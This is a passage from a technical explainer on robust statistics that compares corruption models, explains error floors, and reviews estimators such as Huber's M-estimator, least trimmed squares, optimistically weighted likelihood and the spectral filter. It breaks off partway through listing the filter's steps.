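The factor of about two in this example is more general. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, studied the problem of deciding which of two known distributions, p or q, produced the data. For each corruption model they considered the smallest sample size at which the two worst-case error probabilities add up to at most 0.1. Writing n(ε) for that sample size, they proved that

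n_Huber(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_Huber(2ε)

n_subtractive(ε) ≲ n_TV(ε) ≲ n_subtractive((2+δ)ε)

n_subtractive(ε) ≲ n_Huber(ε) ≲ n_subtractive((1+δ)ε)

Here ≲ means "at most a constant times", where the constant does not depend on p, q or ε, and δ can be any fixed positive number. A test under 3 percent TV corruption therefore needs at most a constant times as much data as a test under 6 percent Huber corruption. The factor of 2 between the corruption rates cannot be reduced in general.

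Without the rescaling, the models can differ a lot in how much data they require. In the paper's example, distribution p gives three outcomes probabilities 1/2 − 10ε, 1/2 + 8ε and 2ε, while q gives them 1/2, 1/2 and 0. On clean data, a single appearance of the third outcome proves that p is the source. A TV adversary can lower that outcome's probability to ε under p and raise it to ε under q, which makes it useless for telling p from q. The test then has to rely on small differences in the other two outcomes and needs a sample of order 1/ε². Huber and subtractive adversaries cannot make the third outcome's two probabilities equal at this ε, so a sample of order 1/ε is enough. By the paper's formulas, TV corruption requires only about 1.4 times as much data as Huber corruption at ε = 0.01, but about 28 times as much at ε = 0.0001.

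Estimates of the centre of a normal distribution show the same pattern. At a rate of 3 percent, the median's worst bias is 0.039 standard deviations under Huber corruption, 0.038 under subtractive corruption and 0.075 under TV corruption. No other method can do substantially better. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves that the smallest possible error in learning a normal distribution, measured in TV distance, is about ε/2 under Huber's model and about ε when the adversary can remove samples as well as add them.

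Adaptive adversaries gain even less in two-hypothesis testing. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that the sample size needed under adaptive corruption at rate ε lies, up to constants, between the sample sizes needed under oblivious corruption at rates (1−δ)ε and (1+δ)ε. The best test limits how much any single record can count for or against p, so even an adversary who has seen the whole dataset can do only limited damage with each record.

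These results concern two known distributions and ignore computing time, which does separate Huber from TV corruption in high dimensions. Suppose the clean data are normal in d dimensions, with an unknown mean and variance 1 in every direction. The best error is then of order ε under both models if computing time is ignored. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, give an algorithm that reaches that error under Huber's model with about d/ε² samples, in time almost proportional to the size of the data. They do the same for linear regression with normal inputs.

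Under TV corruption, the known efficient algorithms have error of order ε√log(1/ε), and there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved this for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of chosen functions. Most standard methods are of this kind. An adversary who shifts the mean by adding records on one side also increases the spread in that direction, which an algorithm can check for, but an adversary who can also delete genuine extreme records can hide the increase.

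Lower bounds of this type are not conclusive, because they cover only one class of algorithms. *High-Dimensional Statistics* describes a tensor estimation problem in p dimensions where algorithms in the class need at least p³ samples, but an efficient spectral method outside it needs only about p². The penalty for TV corruption is also small at ordinary corruption rates. Ignoring constants, the factor √log(1/ε) is 1.9 at ε = 0.03 and 2.6 at ε = 0.001.

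### Nasty and malicious noise

For classification, the gap between two corruption models can be far larger than a factor of two. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the rates of malicious and nasty noise that efficient learning algorithms can tolerate. How much these rates differ depends on whether the algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs or only for one fixed in advance.

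Malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for a learning algorithm that must work for every input distribution. A class of functions that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise at rate ε is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with somewhat larger error. At ε = 0.03, the best error that a deterministic rule can guarantee under malicious noise is typically 3.1 percent. Converting an algorithm with that guarantee to handle nasty noise gives an error of 6.1 percent, compared with the best possible 6 percent. The proof works because removing clean examples only changes the input distribution, and the algorithm can already handle any input distribution.

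This argument fails for a fixed input distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct, for any ratio r, a class that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise at some rate ε, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to 51 percent accuracy with nasty noise at rate ε/r. The learner has to recover a secret key encoded in the labels of certain inputs. Malicious noise can add a contradictory copy of a key bit, which reveals the tampering, whereas nasty noise can overwrite the bit so that the learner cannot detect the change.

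The class is artificial, and whether natural classes behave the same way is an open question. The gap is at most a factor of two in the corruption rate for algorithms whose output does not change when two copies of an input with opposite labels are added to the sample. Against such an algorithm, a malicious adversary can imitate a replacement by using one bad example to cancel a good one and another to take its place.

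### Objections to Huber's model

Bad records are often not independent. A seller may read the genuine reviews before writing the fakes, or paste the same fake a hundred times. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) shows that any method that works on n records against an oblivious adversary can be made to work about equally well against the adaptive version of that adversary. To do this, one collects a much larger file and runs the method on n records chosen from it at random, so the adversary cannot know which records the method will use. The result covers additive, subtractive, replacement and label-only corruption, and partly adaptive adversaries such as malicious noise.

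However, the bound on the size of the larger file grows like n⁴, so a method that needs 1,000 records could require a file of the order of a trillion. The true requirement may be much smaller, but the increase isn't always negligible. Blanc and Valiant prove that if n records are enough to estimate the number of distinct values in a population when an oblivious adversary deletes some of them, about n² can be needed when the adversary is adaptive. They also cite a problem with infinitely many possible records that is solvable under oblivious additive corruption but not under adaptive additive corruption, however large the sample. Dependence between bad records is therefore a weak reason to abandon Huber's model when estimating something simple like a median, but a better reason in delicate high-dimensional problems.

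Huber's model does not require a file to have a fixed fraction of bad records. The number of bad records varies by chance, and ε only has to be an upper bound on the corruption rate, because part of Q may be clean. Errors that occur together are a bigger problem because they make the number of bad records vary much more. Suppose a file consists of 100 daily batches of 100 records, and a faulty script ruins each batch independently with probability 0.03. The expected number of bad records is 300, the same as if each record were corrupted independently at that rate, but the standard deviation is 171 instead of 17. To cover 99 percent of such files, an analyst needs an upper bound of about 7 percent on the fraction of bad records. If the records are labeled by batch or source, modeling the different rates directly is better.

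The assumption that the clean part fits the chosen family exactly is harder to defend. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) note in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* that real data rarely come exactly from a normal distribution. Analysts usually count the misfit as corruption. If the clean distribution is within TV distance τ of some member of the family, the corrupted distribution is within ε + τ of that member, and the analyst can use the TV model with corruption rate ε + τ. The target is then that member, since the true clean distribution may lie outside the family.

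That remedy gives up some of the protection of Huber's model. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every class of distributions that is learnable from clean data stays learnable, up to an error proportional to ε, when an adversary adds samples. They also show that this is not true when an adversary removes samples. In their counterexample, each distribution in the class has one special value that identifies it. A learner with clean data only has to see that value once, but an adversary can delete every record that contains it. Normal distributions and other common families do not have this weakness.

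Critics are right that the model is too pessimistic when annotators flip labels at random. Blanc and colleagues point out that many efficient algorithms can be modified to reach any desired accuracy under random flips at a rate below one half, whereas under malicious or nasty noise the error generally cannot fall much below the noise rate. A guarantee under Huber's model still holds for random flips, since they are one possible choice of the contaminating distribution Q, but it is weaker than the data would allow.

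Wrongly assuming that errors are random is the more dangerous mistake. In Khan and Misri's experiment, wrong labels that matched the model's own tendency to confuse certain classes reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones at the same rate. Human annotators also tend to confuse similar options. Before relying on a random-flip model, an analyst should therefore have a sample of records carefully relabeled and check whether the error rate varies with the class or the input.

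Even when a milder model is correct, it may not help much at realistic sample sizes. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas analyse a restricted form of subtraction, in which each clean record goes missing with probability at most ε, regardless of its content. With enough data, an estimator can find the mean of a normal distribution to any accuracy, even if ε is above one half. But part of the required sample size grows exponentially in the square of 1/error, so halving the target error raises that part to the fourth power.

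### Choosing a model

The most useful evidence is who could add, delete or edit records and what they could see at the time. If several processes corrupted the data, the TV model at the sum of their rates covers all the oblivious ones. An analyst who only has a method for Huber's model can run it at twice the suspected TV rate as a rough check, but the proof behind that factor covers two-hypothesis testing, not every estimation problem.

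| What happened during collection | Model to use |
|---|---|
| Bad records joined the file and the good ones stayed | Huber |
| Good records went missing for reasons related to their content | subtractive |
| Good records went missing and bad ones joined, or the clean data fit the family only roughly | TV |
| Somebody who had seen the file chose which records to change | adaptive replacement or nasty noise |
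| An attacker controlled a random share of the contributors | malicious noise |
| Annotators made mistakes at the same rate on every record | random flips |
| Annotators made more mistakes on one class than on another | class-conditional flips |
| Annotators did worse on hard inputs but were mostly right on each | Massart noise |
| Inputs are reliable, but errors may concentrate anywhere | agnostic noise |

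## The error that more data cannot remove

Suppose an analyst knows that a file of product reviews follows Huber's model with ε exactly 0.05, and wants to estimate the share of genuine reviews that are positive. The file has millions of records, of which 62 percent are positive. If every bad record is positive, the genuine share is 60 percent, because 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.62. If every bad record is negative, it is 65.3 percent, because 0.95 × 0.653 ≈ 0.62. With more records, the analyst could measure the 62 percent more precisely, but the range from 60 to 65.3 would stay just as wide. The safest guess is the midpoint, which can be wrong by up to 2.6 points.

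Those 2.6 points are an error floor, the worst-case error that remains for every estimator at any sample size. The analyst here knows ε, so the floor comes entirely from not knowing Q.

### Two clean distributions behind the same data

The same argument works for any kind of data. Take two parameter values θ₁ and θ₂ whose clean distributions P₁ and P₂ have densities p₁ and p₂, and let T be the TV distance between P₁ and P₂. Suppose first that T equals ε/(1−ε). Let Q₁ put its records where p₂ exceeds p₁, and let Q₂ put its records where p₁ exceeds p₂:

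q₁(x) = max(p₂(x) − p₁(x), 0) / T

q₂(x) = max(p₁(x) − p₂(x), 0) / T

Both are proper densities, because the area by which p₂ exceeds p₁ is exactly T, and so is the area by which p₁ exceeds p₂. Since ε/T = 1−ε, the corruption fills the gap between the two densities:

(1−ε)p₁ + εq₁ = (1−ε) max(p₁, p₂) = (1−ε)p₂ + εq₂

The two corrupted distributions are identical. If T is smaller than ε/(1−ε), the adversary can draw the remaining corruption from the same arbitrary distribution in both cases.

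An estimator applied to such data produces the same distribution of estimates whether the true parameter is θ₁ or θ₂. Every estimate is at least |θ₁ − θ₂|/2 away from one of these two values. So for at least one of them, the error is that large with probability at least one half, at any sample size.

If T is larger than ε/(1−ε), the construction fails, because a mixture that fits both p₁ and p₂ would need a density of at least (1−ε) max(p₁, p₂) everywhere, and this lower bound integrates to more than 1.

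### The floor for the centre of a normal distribution

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres Δ apart, the TV distance is 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1. Setting this equal to ε/(1−ε) and solving for half the distance gives

floor = Δ/2 = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε)))

This is also the median's worst-case bias under Huber's model, so with unlimited data no estimator has a smaller worst-case error than the median. On clean data the median's standard error is about 1.25/√n, and the last column shows the sample size at which it equals the floor.

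| Corruption rate | Floor, in standard deviations | Samples at which the median's standard error equals the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 9,800 |
| 3% | 0.039 | 1,045 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 360 |
| 10% | 0.140 | 80 |
| 20% | 0.319 | 15 |

For small ε, the floor is about 1.25ε and the sample size in the last column is about 1/ε². Beyond that size, more data of the same kind hardly help. At 5 percent corruption, the median of 360 records has a worst-case root-mean-square error of just under 0.1. Ten times as many records reduce it to 0.07, and no number of records brings it below 0.066. The mean of 230 records known to be clean has a standard error of 0.066.

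The corrupted records that produce the error floor look like ordinary data. With ε = 0.05 and possible centres at −0.066 and 0.066, Q₁ has a density close to x·exp(−x²/2) on the positive side. The corrupted records peak about one standard deviation above the middle, and 99 percent of them lie within three. The full dataset has a standard deviation of 1.03 and no separate cluster, so discarding outliers removes almost none of the corrupted records.

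### How the floor depends on the problem

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, turned the two-point argument into a lower bound for every estimation problem under the model. Let L(θ₁, θ₂) be the loss from reporting θ₁ when the truth is θ₂. Up to a constant factor, the worst-case loss is at least the larger of two terms:

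- the best possible worst-case loss on n clean records
- ω(ε), the largest L(θ₁, θ₂) among pairs with TV(P_θ₁, P_θ₂) ≤ ε/(1−ε)

The first term usually shrinks as n grows, but the second, called the modulus of continuity, doesn't depend on n. It measures how much the parameter can change while the clean distribution changes by only about ε in TV distance. If a large change in the parameter barely changes the clean distribution, a little corruption can hide that change, and the error stays large however much data we collect.

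In Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, the three show that this bound is achievable when the loss is the squared TV distance between the estimated and the true clean distribution. The worst-case loss is then of the order of the larger of

min over δ of [log N(δ)/n + δ²] and ε²

Here N(δ) is the length of the shortest list of candidate distributions such that every member of the family is within TV distance δ of some candidate. A smaller δ guarantees a candidate closer to the truth, but it can make the list longer, and choosing from a longer list takes more data. The best δ balances these two effects, and under mild conditions it gives the ordinary error rate on clean data.

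The proof relies on a test between two candidates. For example, the test can decide whether a normal distribution is centred at 0 or 1 by counting the records below 0.5. The clean share is 69 percent in the first case and 31 percent in the second, and 5 percent corruption can move it by at most 5 points. Chen and colleagues bound the sum of the two error probabilities by 4·exp(−n(T − 2ε)²/2), where T is the difference between the two clean shares. For 200 records, this bound is about 0.001. With enough records, coarse decisions like this one can therefore become as reliable as the analyst wants, even though the exact centre stays uncertain. A tournament of such tests over the whole list of candidates gives an estimator that achieves the rate without needing ε as an input.

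The table gives the two terms for several problems, as errors rather than squared errors and without constants.

| Problem | Error on clean data | Term due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Centre or covariance matrix of a d-dimensional normal | √(d/n) | ε |
| Density with smoothness β, total error | n^(−β/(2β+1)) | ε |
| Linear regression where s of d inputs matter | (σ/κ)·√(s·log(ed/s)/n) | σε/κ |
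| Main directions of variation, each using s of d variables | (1/λ)·√(s·log(ed/s)/n) | ε/λ |
| Noisily observed function with smoothness β, error at the worst point | (log n/n)^(β/(2β+1)) | ε^(2β/(2β+1)) |

In the regression row, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and κ measures how much the inputs vary. If the inputs vary little, a change in the slopes hardly affects the data, so the floor is higher. In the row below, λ is the extra variance along the main directions, and the floor is again higher when λ is small.

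The last row has a different power of ε because a narrow bump in a function can be tall but barely change the distribution of the data. For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the corruption term is 0.046, more than four times ε.

Corruption adds little to the error as long as its term is smaller than the clean-data error. For estimating the centre of a normal distribution from n records in d dimensions, Chen and colleagues put the number of tolerable bad records at order √(nd). Ignoring constants, that is 100 out of 10,000 records in one dimension and 1,000 out of 10,000 in a hundred dimensions. The floor is no lower in high dimensions, but more data is needed before the clean-data error falls below it.

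### Why fitting Q as well doesn't help

Modelling the corruption by fitting (1−ε)N(θ, 1) + εQ, with a flexible density for Q, does not remove the error floor if Q is unrestricted. The two-point construction extends to many candidate centres if the corrupted density is (1−ε) times the highest of the clean densities at each point. The bounds that Diakonikolas and colleagues prove in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* imply that one corrupted distribution can fit every centre in an interval of width √(2π)·ε/(1−ε). At ε = 0.05 the width is 0.132, twice the floor. The likelihood is flat across that interval, so the software's starting point or smoothing penalty determines which centre it reports, and each centre has its own plausible estimate of Q.

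Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, show what this means for large-scale testing. A geneticist might have one measurement for each of n genes. Most come from a normal background distribution with unknown mean and variance, and up to k come from arbitrary other distributions. The usual method estimates the background from the same data and flags the genes that stand out from it.

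Roquain and Verzelen prove that if k of the n measurements are not background, and k is much larger than n/log n, no procedure can match one that knows the background distribution in both limiting false discoveries and finding real ones. If k is much smaller than n/log n, simple robust estimates of the background are enough to match it. The logarithm appears because flagging depends on the far tails of the background distribution, where small errors in the estimate have large effects. With 10,000 genes, the cut-off can lie more than four standard deviations out, and underestimating the spread by 5 percent then makes about 2.5 times as many background genes cross it. Roquain and Verzelen consider routine use of methods that estimate the background questionable once about 10 percent of the measurements are not background.

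Restricting Q can remove the error floor. For example, if the bad records fall only on the right, the left tail is nearly clean and can be used to estimate the centre and spread. Roquain and Verzelen cite earlier work proving that this approach nearly matches a procedure that is given the background distribution, but they note that real signals more often appear on both sides. Assuming that Q is itself normal usually makes θ identifiable too. Each restriction adds information that is not in the data, and if it is wrong, the estimate can be biased again.

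### Clean inputs and corrupted responses

In regression, a restriction on where corruption can occur may be easier to defend than one on its shape. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* allows corruption only in the responses, at the same rate ε for every input. The inputs and the clean noise are normal, and the noise has standard deviation σ. For d inputs and small enough ε, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the best possible error in the slopes is of order

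σ(√(d/n) + ε/√log(nε²/d + e))

where e is 2.718. Under Huber's model the second term is just ε. Here it tends to zero as n grows, so there is no floor.

When the model has a single input, corruption can shift the median response at any value of that input by about 1.25εσ. If the input is 1, this shift changes the slope by 1.25εσ, but if the input is 4, it changes the slope by only a quarter as much. An analyst can therefore discard the records with small inputs and fit a line to the rest by median regression, which minimises absolute instead of squared errors. If n(t) records have inputs of size at least t, the error is of order (σ/t)(1/√n(t) + ε), and t can rise slowly as the sample grows. Under these assumptions, extreme inputs are the most useful ones, because the local corruption rate is still only ε. Robust methods usually trim them because bad records there have so much leverage.

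The corruption term shrinks slowly as records are added. For one input and ε = 0.05, again ignoring constants, it is 0.027 at 10,000 records and 0.018 at a million. Reducing it to half its value at 10,000 records takes more than 200 million records. The term is smaller when the inputs have heavier tails. If they follow a Laplace distribution, it is 0.006 at a million records. The tails don't affect the rate on clean data or under Huber's model.

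An earlier published lower bound implied that clean inputs bring no benefit. Diakonikolas and colleagues trace the mistake to a construction that changed the distribution of the inputs. The benefit depends heavily on clean inputs, because the error floor returns if the bad records can have altered inputs, even when the local corruption rate never exceeds about one half. The floor also returns when errors can concentrate at particular inputs. The benefit is limited to slopes. An unknown intercept keeps its floor because the two-point construction works at every input at once.

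High dimensions also create a computational problem. Nearly all input vectors have about the same length, so discarding the short ones does not help. The optimal estimator instead searches for large inputs separately in every direction, which is infeasible when d is large. Ordinary median regression is fast, but its error is of order σ(√(d/n) + ε).

Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that fast algorithms can't do much better. To reach an error of σδ with δ well below ε, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a precision that corresponds to about d^(c·ε²/δ²) samples, for some constant c. With unlimited computation, a number of samples proportional to d is enough for fixed ε and δ. They derive the same barrier for tests based on low-degree polynomials from the statistical query result, so it adds little independent support. *High-Dimensional Statistics*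 lists problems that efficient algorithms solve even though the low-degree approach predicts they are hard.

Both the error floor and the barrier disappear if corruption is restricted further, so that it affects only the noise and is independent of the inputs. The error is then of order σ√(d/(n(1−ε)²)), so corrupting 5 percent of the records increases the error about as much as losing 10 percent of them.

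### Is the worst case realistic?

The distributions Q₁ and Q₂ in the two-point argument depend on the exact shapes of two clean distributions. Errors from a tired annotator or faulty sensor are not designed to follow Q₁ or Q₂, which raises doubt about how relevant the floor is to real data. Roquain and Verzelen partly accept this objection, since their impossibility result holds at a least favourable configuration and they note that data far from it may be easier.

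However, ordinary data errors can cause a bias close to the floor. If an instrument reads one standard deviation too high on 5 percent of the records, the median moves by 0.044, two-thirds of the floor, and the file still looks almost normal. An analyst who knew about the fault could correct for it, but under Huber's model the source is unknown.

Harmless corruption leaves limited room for improvement. Suppose Q equals the clean distribution, so the file is exactly N(0, 1). A clean centre of 0.066 would then require more records above 0.81 than the file contains, and about 10,000 records are enough to detect the shortfall. To rule out a centre of 0.01, the analyst would have to look beyond 5.1 standard deviations, where only one record in seven million falls, and trust that the normal shape holds that far out.

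An analyst could also average over likely sources of corruption instead of guarding against the worst one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* recommends average-case analysis for judging algorithms because worst-case inputs may almost never occur. Averaging over corruption requires a probability distribution over possible Qs, and an analyst who doesn't know the source has little basis for choosing one. In simulations by Roquain and Verzelen, methods suited to standard kinds of signal did better than the simple robust procedure on those signals but were less reliable on extreme ones.

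Roquain and Verzelen also offer a way to check how close a file is to the worst case. Given an upper bound on the number of contaminated measurements, their method computes a confidence region for the background distribution. The analyst can then rerun the analysis with different backgrounds from that region. If nearly the same genes stand out each time, not knowing Q matters little for that file. If some backgrounds in the region yield no discoveries, they advise reporting none.

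## Replacing maximum likelihood when the corruption rate is known

An analyst who knows ε knows roughly how many records are corrupted, but not which ones. Maximum likelihood gives every record equal weight. Robust methods cap the influence of each record, discard about a fraction ε of the records, or search for a model that fits most of the data. Most need ε, or an upper bound on it, as input.

### Estimating a single centre

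In the earlier normal data, 95 percent of the records come from N(0, 1) and 5 percent are exactly 10. The mean, which is the MLE, is 0.5. Suppose the analyst knows the clean standard deviation and wants to estimate only the centre.

The mean is the value t at which the distances x_i − t sum to zero, so a record twice as far away pulls twice as hard. An M-estimator replaces the distance with a function ψ, usually a bounded one, and solves

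Σ ψ(x_i − t) = 0

For the median, ψ is +1 for records above t and −1 for records below it. Huber's M-estimator clips the score instead. Its ψ(u) equals u between −c and c, and stays at −c or c outside that range. Nearby records then count as they do in the mean, and distant ones as they do in the median. If all the bad records lie far out on one side, each pulls with the full force c, and the bias is about

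εc / ((1−ε)(2Φ(c) − 1))

where 2Φ(c) − 1 is the share of clean records within c of the centre. With the usual choice of c = 1.345, the bias at ε = 0.05 is 0.086, whether the bad records are at 10 or at 10,000. As c approaches zero, the formula approaches the median's bias of 0.066. As c grows, the bias grows without limit, like that of the mean.

An analyst who knows ε can tune c to it. Huber (1964) derived the c that minimises the worst-case variance under symmetric contamination. This c is about 1.4 at a corruption rate of 5 percent and 1.9 at 1 percent.

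Tukey's M-estimator gives no weight to distant records. Its ψ(u) is u(1 − u²/c²)² between −c and c and zero outside, usually with c = 4.685. A record's influence therefore peaks at about 2.1 standard deviations from the estimate and falls to zero at c, so the points at 10 have no effect.

Trimming discards records instead of limiting their influence. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of records from each end and averages the rest. In the example, dropping 5 percent from each end removes all the bad records at the top, but it also removes the lowest 5 percent, which are genuine, and so leaves a bias of 0.113. Least trimmed squares (LTS) drops the records that fit worst. It finds the subset of h records with the smallest sum of squared distances from its own mean, and uses that mean as the estimate. With h at 95 percent of the records, it drops exactly the records at 10.

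The table gives large-sample results at a corruption rate of 5 percent. An efficiency of 64 percent means that the mean would reach the same precision with 64 percent as many clean records.

| Method | Estimate with 5% of points at 10 | Worst-case bias | Efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | unlimited | 100% |
| Median | 0.066 | 0.066 | 64% |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 95% |
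| Tukey, c = 4.685 | 0 | 0.093 | 95% |
| Trimmed mean, 5% from each end | 0.113 | 0.113 | 97% |
| LTS, keeping 95% | 0 | 0.144 | 72% |

Tukey's estimator and LTS find the true centre here because the points at 10 are far from the rest. An adversary does more damage by placing the bad records about two standard deviations above the centre, where Tukey's ψ is near its peak and LTS still keeps them. Both estimators are then more biased than the median.

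Of the methods in the table, the median has the smallest worst-case bias but uses clean data least efficiently. Which matters more depends on the sample size. When the 5 percent of bad records all lie far out on one side, Huber's estimator has a smaller root-mean-square error than the median up to roughly 160 records, and a larger one beyond that.

LTS loses efficiency quickly as it trims more. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) cites an efficiency of about 7 percent when LTS keeps only half the records. But trimming too little is worse. If an analyst trims 4 percent from each end when 5 percent of the records are bad, the trimmed mean is off by 0.20 when the bad records are at 10 and by 1.2 when they are at 100.

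### When the scale is unknown

Huber's and Tukey's estimators measure distance in standard deviations of the clean data, which analysts usually have to estimate. A common choice is the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation on normal data. Corruption inflates this estimate, by 6 percent in the example and by 38 percent if a fifth of the records lie far out on one side. This widens the cut-offs and gives bad records more influence.

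Klooster and Nielsen simulated this with 400 records, 20 percent of them outliers above the largest clean record. When the outliers were 3 standard deviations above that record, Tukey's estimator had no measurable bias with the true scale and a bias of 0.087 with the MAD. When they were 1 standard deviation above it, the biases were 0.176 and 0.505. At both distances, Huber's estimator had a bias of 0.415 with the true scale and 0.501 with the MAD, and the median, which needs no scale, had a bias of 0.318.

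Underestimating the scale can be even worse for Tukey's estimator. In a simulation with 40 percent outliers, the estimate moved to the outliers once the assumed scale fell below about 0.6 times the true scale.

LTS had a bias of at most 0.002 in the simulations with 20 percent outliers, but the comparison favours LTS because every outlier lay outside the range of the clean data, as the method assumes. Huber's model also allows bad records inside that range, and these cause the bias of 0.144 in the table.

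To estimate a single centre, LTS only has to compare runs of neighbouring records in sorted order. Regression has far too many subsets to check each one, so programs alternate between fitting the model and keeping the h records with the smallest residuals. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, adapt this scheme to time series, where one bad record spoils the transitions both into and out of it. They take the number of bad records as given and start from the ordinary fit to the corrupted data, since it is unclear whether a random start leads to the right answer.

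Clipping also protects less in regression. A record's influence on the slope is its input times its clipped residual, so clipping puts no limit on the influence of an extreme input. Huber's estimator is therefore better suited to data with corrupted responses and reliable inputs.

### Minimum total variation fitting

The methods above all change how much single records count. Minimum-TV fitting changes the distance between data and model, and so works for any family of distributions. It chooses the parameter value

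t̂ = the t that minimises TV(M, P_t)

where M is the distribution of the corrupted data. Under Huber's model, the true P_θ is within ε of M. The chosen distribution is at least as close to M, so it is within 2ε of P_θ. For the centre of a normal distribution at ε = 0.05, this limits the bias to 0.25. On the data with 5 percent of points at 10 the bias is zero, because N(0, 1) is the only normal distribution with standard deviation 1 that is within 0.05 of the data.

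The fit is hard to compute. A finite sample has TV distance 1 from every continuous distribution, because a continuous distribution gives the sampled points probability zero. The analyst must therefore smooth the data first, and the accuracy lost on clean data depends on the smoothing method. The distance is also neither smooth nor convex in t, so an optimiser can stop at a poor fit. Dewaskar and colleagues note that there are no ready-made routines like those for maximum likelihood.

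### The optimistically weighted likelihood

Dewaskar and colleagues approximate the minimum-TV fit with steps that are easier to compute. Their optimistically weighted likelihood (OWL) assumes that the data would fit the model if their distribution changed by at most ε in TV distance, and it searches for such a change:

1. Start from some parameter value t, such as the MLE.
2. Give record i a weight w_i, where the weights sum to 1 and ½Σ|w_i − 1/n| ≤ ε. Of all such weights, choose those that minimise the KL divergence from the reweighted data to the current model.
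3. Refit by maximising the weighted log-likelihood Σ w_i log p_t(x_i) over t.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles.

Step 2 limits how much weight the algorithm can move between records. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.05, it can move at most the weight of 50 records. It takes weight mostly from records that are improbable under the current model and must give that weight to other records.

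Step 2 is a convex problem, and step 3 is weighted maximum likelihood, which for many models requires only a simple change to the usual routine. The divergence never increases from one round to the next, but the algorithm can converge to a saddle point instead of the best fit. For continuous data, step 2 should also include a smoothed estimate of the data's density. Dewaskar and colleagues often omit this estimate because it is slow to compute, and in their simulations omitting it made almost no difference.

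They tried OWL on the two-cluster data from the discussion of maximum likelihood. In these data, 5 percent of the 1,000 points lie between the clusters, at least six standard deviations from both centres. With ε set to the true 0.05, OWL's fitted density was much less distorted than the MLE's. They give a plot but no error figures, so the result illustrates the method without measuring its accuracy.

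Further simulations used 50 random seeds. On three clusters in ten dimensions, OWL stayed accurate while the MLE and an older weighted-likelihood method did significantly worse. The older method was slightly better than OWL on a single multivariate normal distribution, and in linear regression OWL was about as good as the best existing robust method.

OWL has the same guarantee as minimum-TV fitting. If ε is at least the true corruption rate and the algorithm finds the global minimum, the fitted distribution is within 2ε of the clean one in TV distance, given enough data and some regularity conditions. At ε = 0.05, the fitted probability of any event is then within 10 percentage points of its probability under the clean distribution.

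The minimum is not always unique. Suppose the centre and the scale are both unknown in the data with 5 percent of points at 10. Every normal distribution whose density is at least 0.95 times the clean density everywhere then fits perfectly within the budget. These distributions have centres from −0.052 to 0.052 and standard deviations from 1 to 1.053, and the algorithm may return any of them.

OWL also needs a weight for every record. Dewaskar and colleagues can solve for thousands of weights, but they say that scaling to datasets larger than a computer's memory is an open problem.

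### Why coordinate-wise medians fail

Suppose now that each record has d = 10,000 coordinates, that the clean records are normal with centre 0 and variance 1 in every direction, and that ε is 0.05. The error floor is still near 0.07 because it does not depend on d. The obvious extension of the median takes the median of each coordinate separately. Each coordinate's median can be off by 0.066, and if all of them are, the Euclidean distance from the true centre is √10,000 × 0.066 = 6.6.

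An adversary can cause this error with records that each look normal. If every bad record has the value 1 in all coordinates, its distance from the centre is 100, and nearly all clean records lie at distances between 98 and 102. A value of 1 is common in any coordinate, and the variance of each column is 0.9975, close to the clean value. Identical copies would be easy to spot, but adding a little random noise hides them and barely weakens the attack. The ordinary mean is off by 5 in this example, so it is more accurate than the coordinate-wise median.

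*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that the geometric median, another natural extension, can also have an error of order ε√d. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the records.

Tukey's median is the point that maximizes the smallest share of records on either side of any hyperplane through it. Its error is of order ε in any dimension. Kanamori, Yokoyama and Kawashima (2024), in *Robust Estimation for Kernel Exponential Families with Smoothed Total Variation Distances*, describe it as a minimum-distance fit. The distance compares data and model only on half-spaces, the regions on one side of a hyperplane, rather than on all events as TV distance does.

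Finding Tukey's median exactly is NP-hard, and approximating it by checking a grid of directions takes time that grows exponentially with d. Kanamori and colleagues also review methods based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network is trained to find events that distinguish the model from the data, while the model is trained to remove the difference. These methods approximate Tukey's median with a practical amount of computation, but their running time has no proven bound.

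### The spectral filter

The bad records in the example can be detected only by combining their coordinates. Along the direction in which all coordinates increase equally, the clean records have variance 1, but the bad ones all lie 100 units from the centre, which raises the total variance to 476.

This follows from a general fact about corrupted means. If a fraction ε of bad records shifts the mean by δ in some direction, those records must lie on average about δ/ε from the true centre in that direction, so they add at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. A large shift in the mean therefore inflates the variance in that direction, however the adversary arranges the bad records.

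In the data with 5 percent of points at 10, the mean shifts by δ = 0.5, so the approximate formula predicts that the variance will increase by 0.25/0.05 = 5. It actually increases by 4.70, to 5.70. The increase is 0.30 smaller than predicted because the clean records are only 95 percent of the data, which subtracts 0.05, and because the variance is measured around the shifted mean, which subtracts δ² = 0.25.

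The spectral filter uses this fact to decide which records to remove:

1. Remove records that are absurdly far from the coordinate-wise median.
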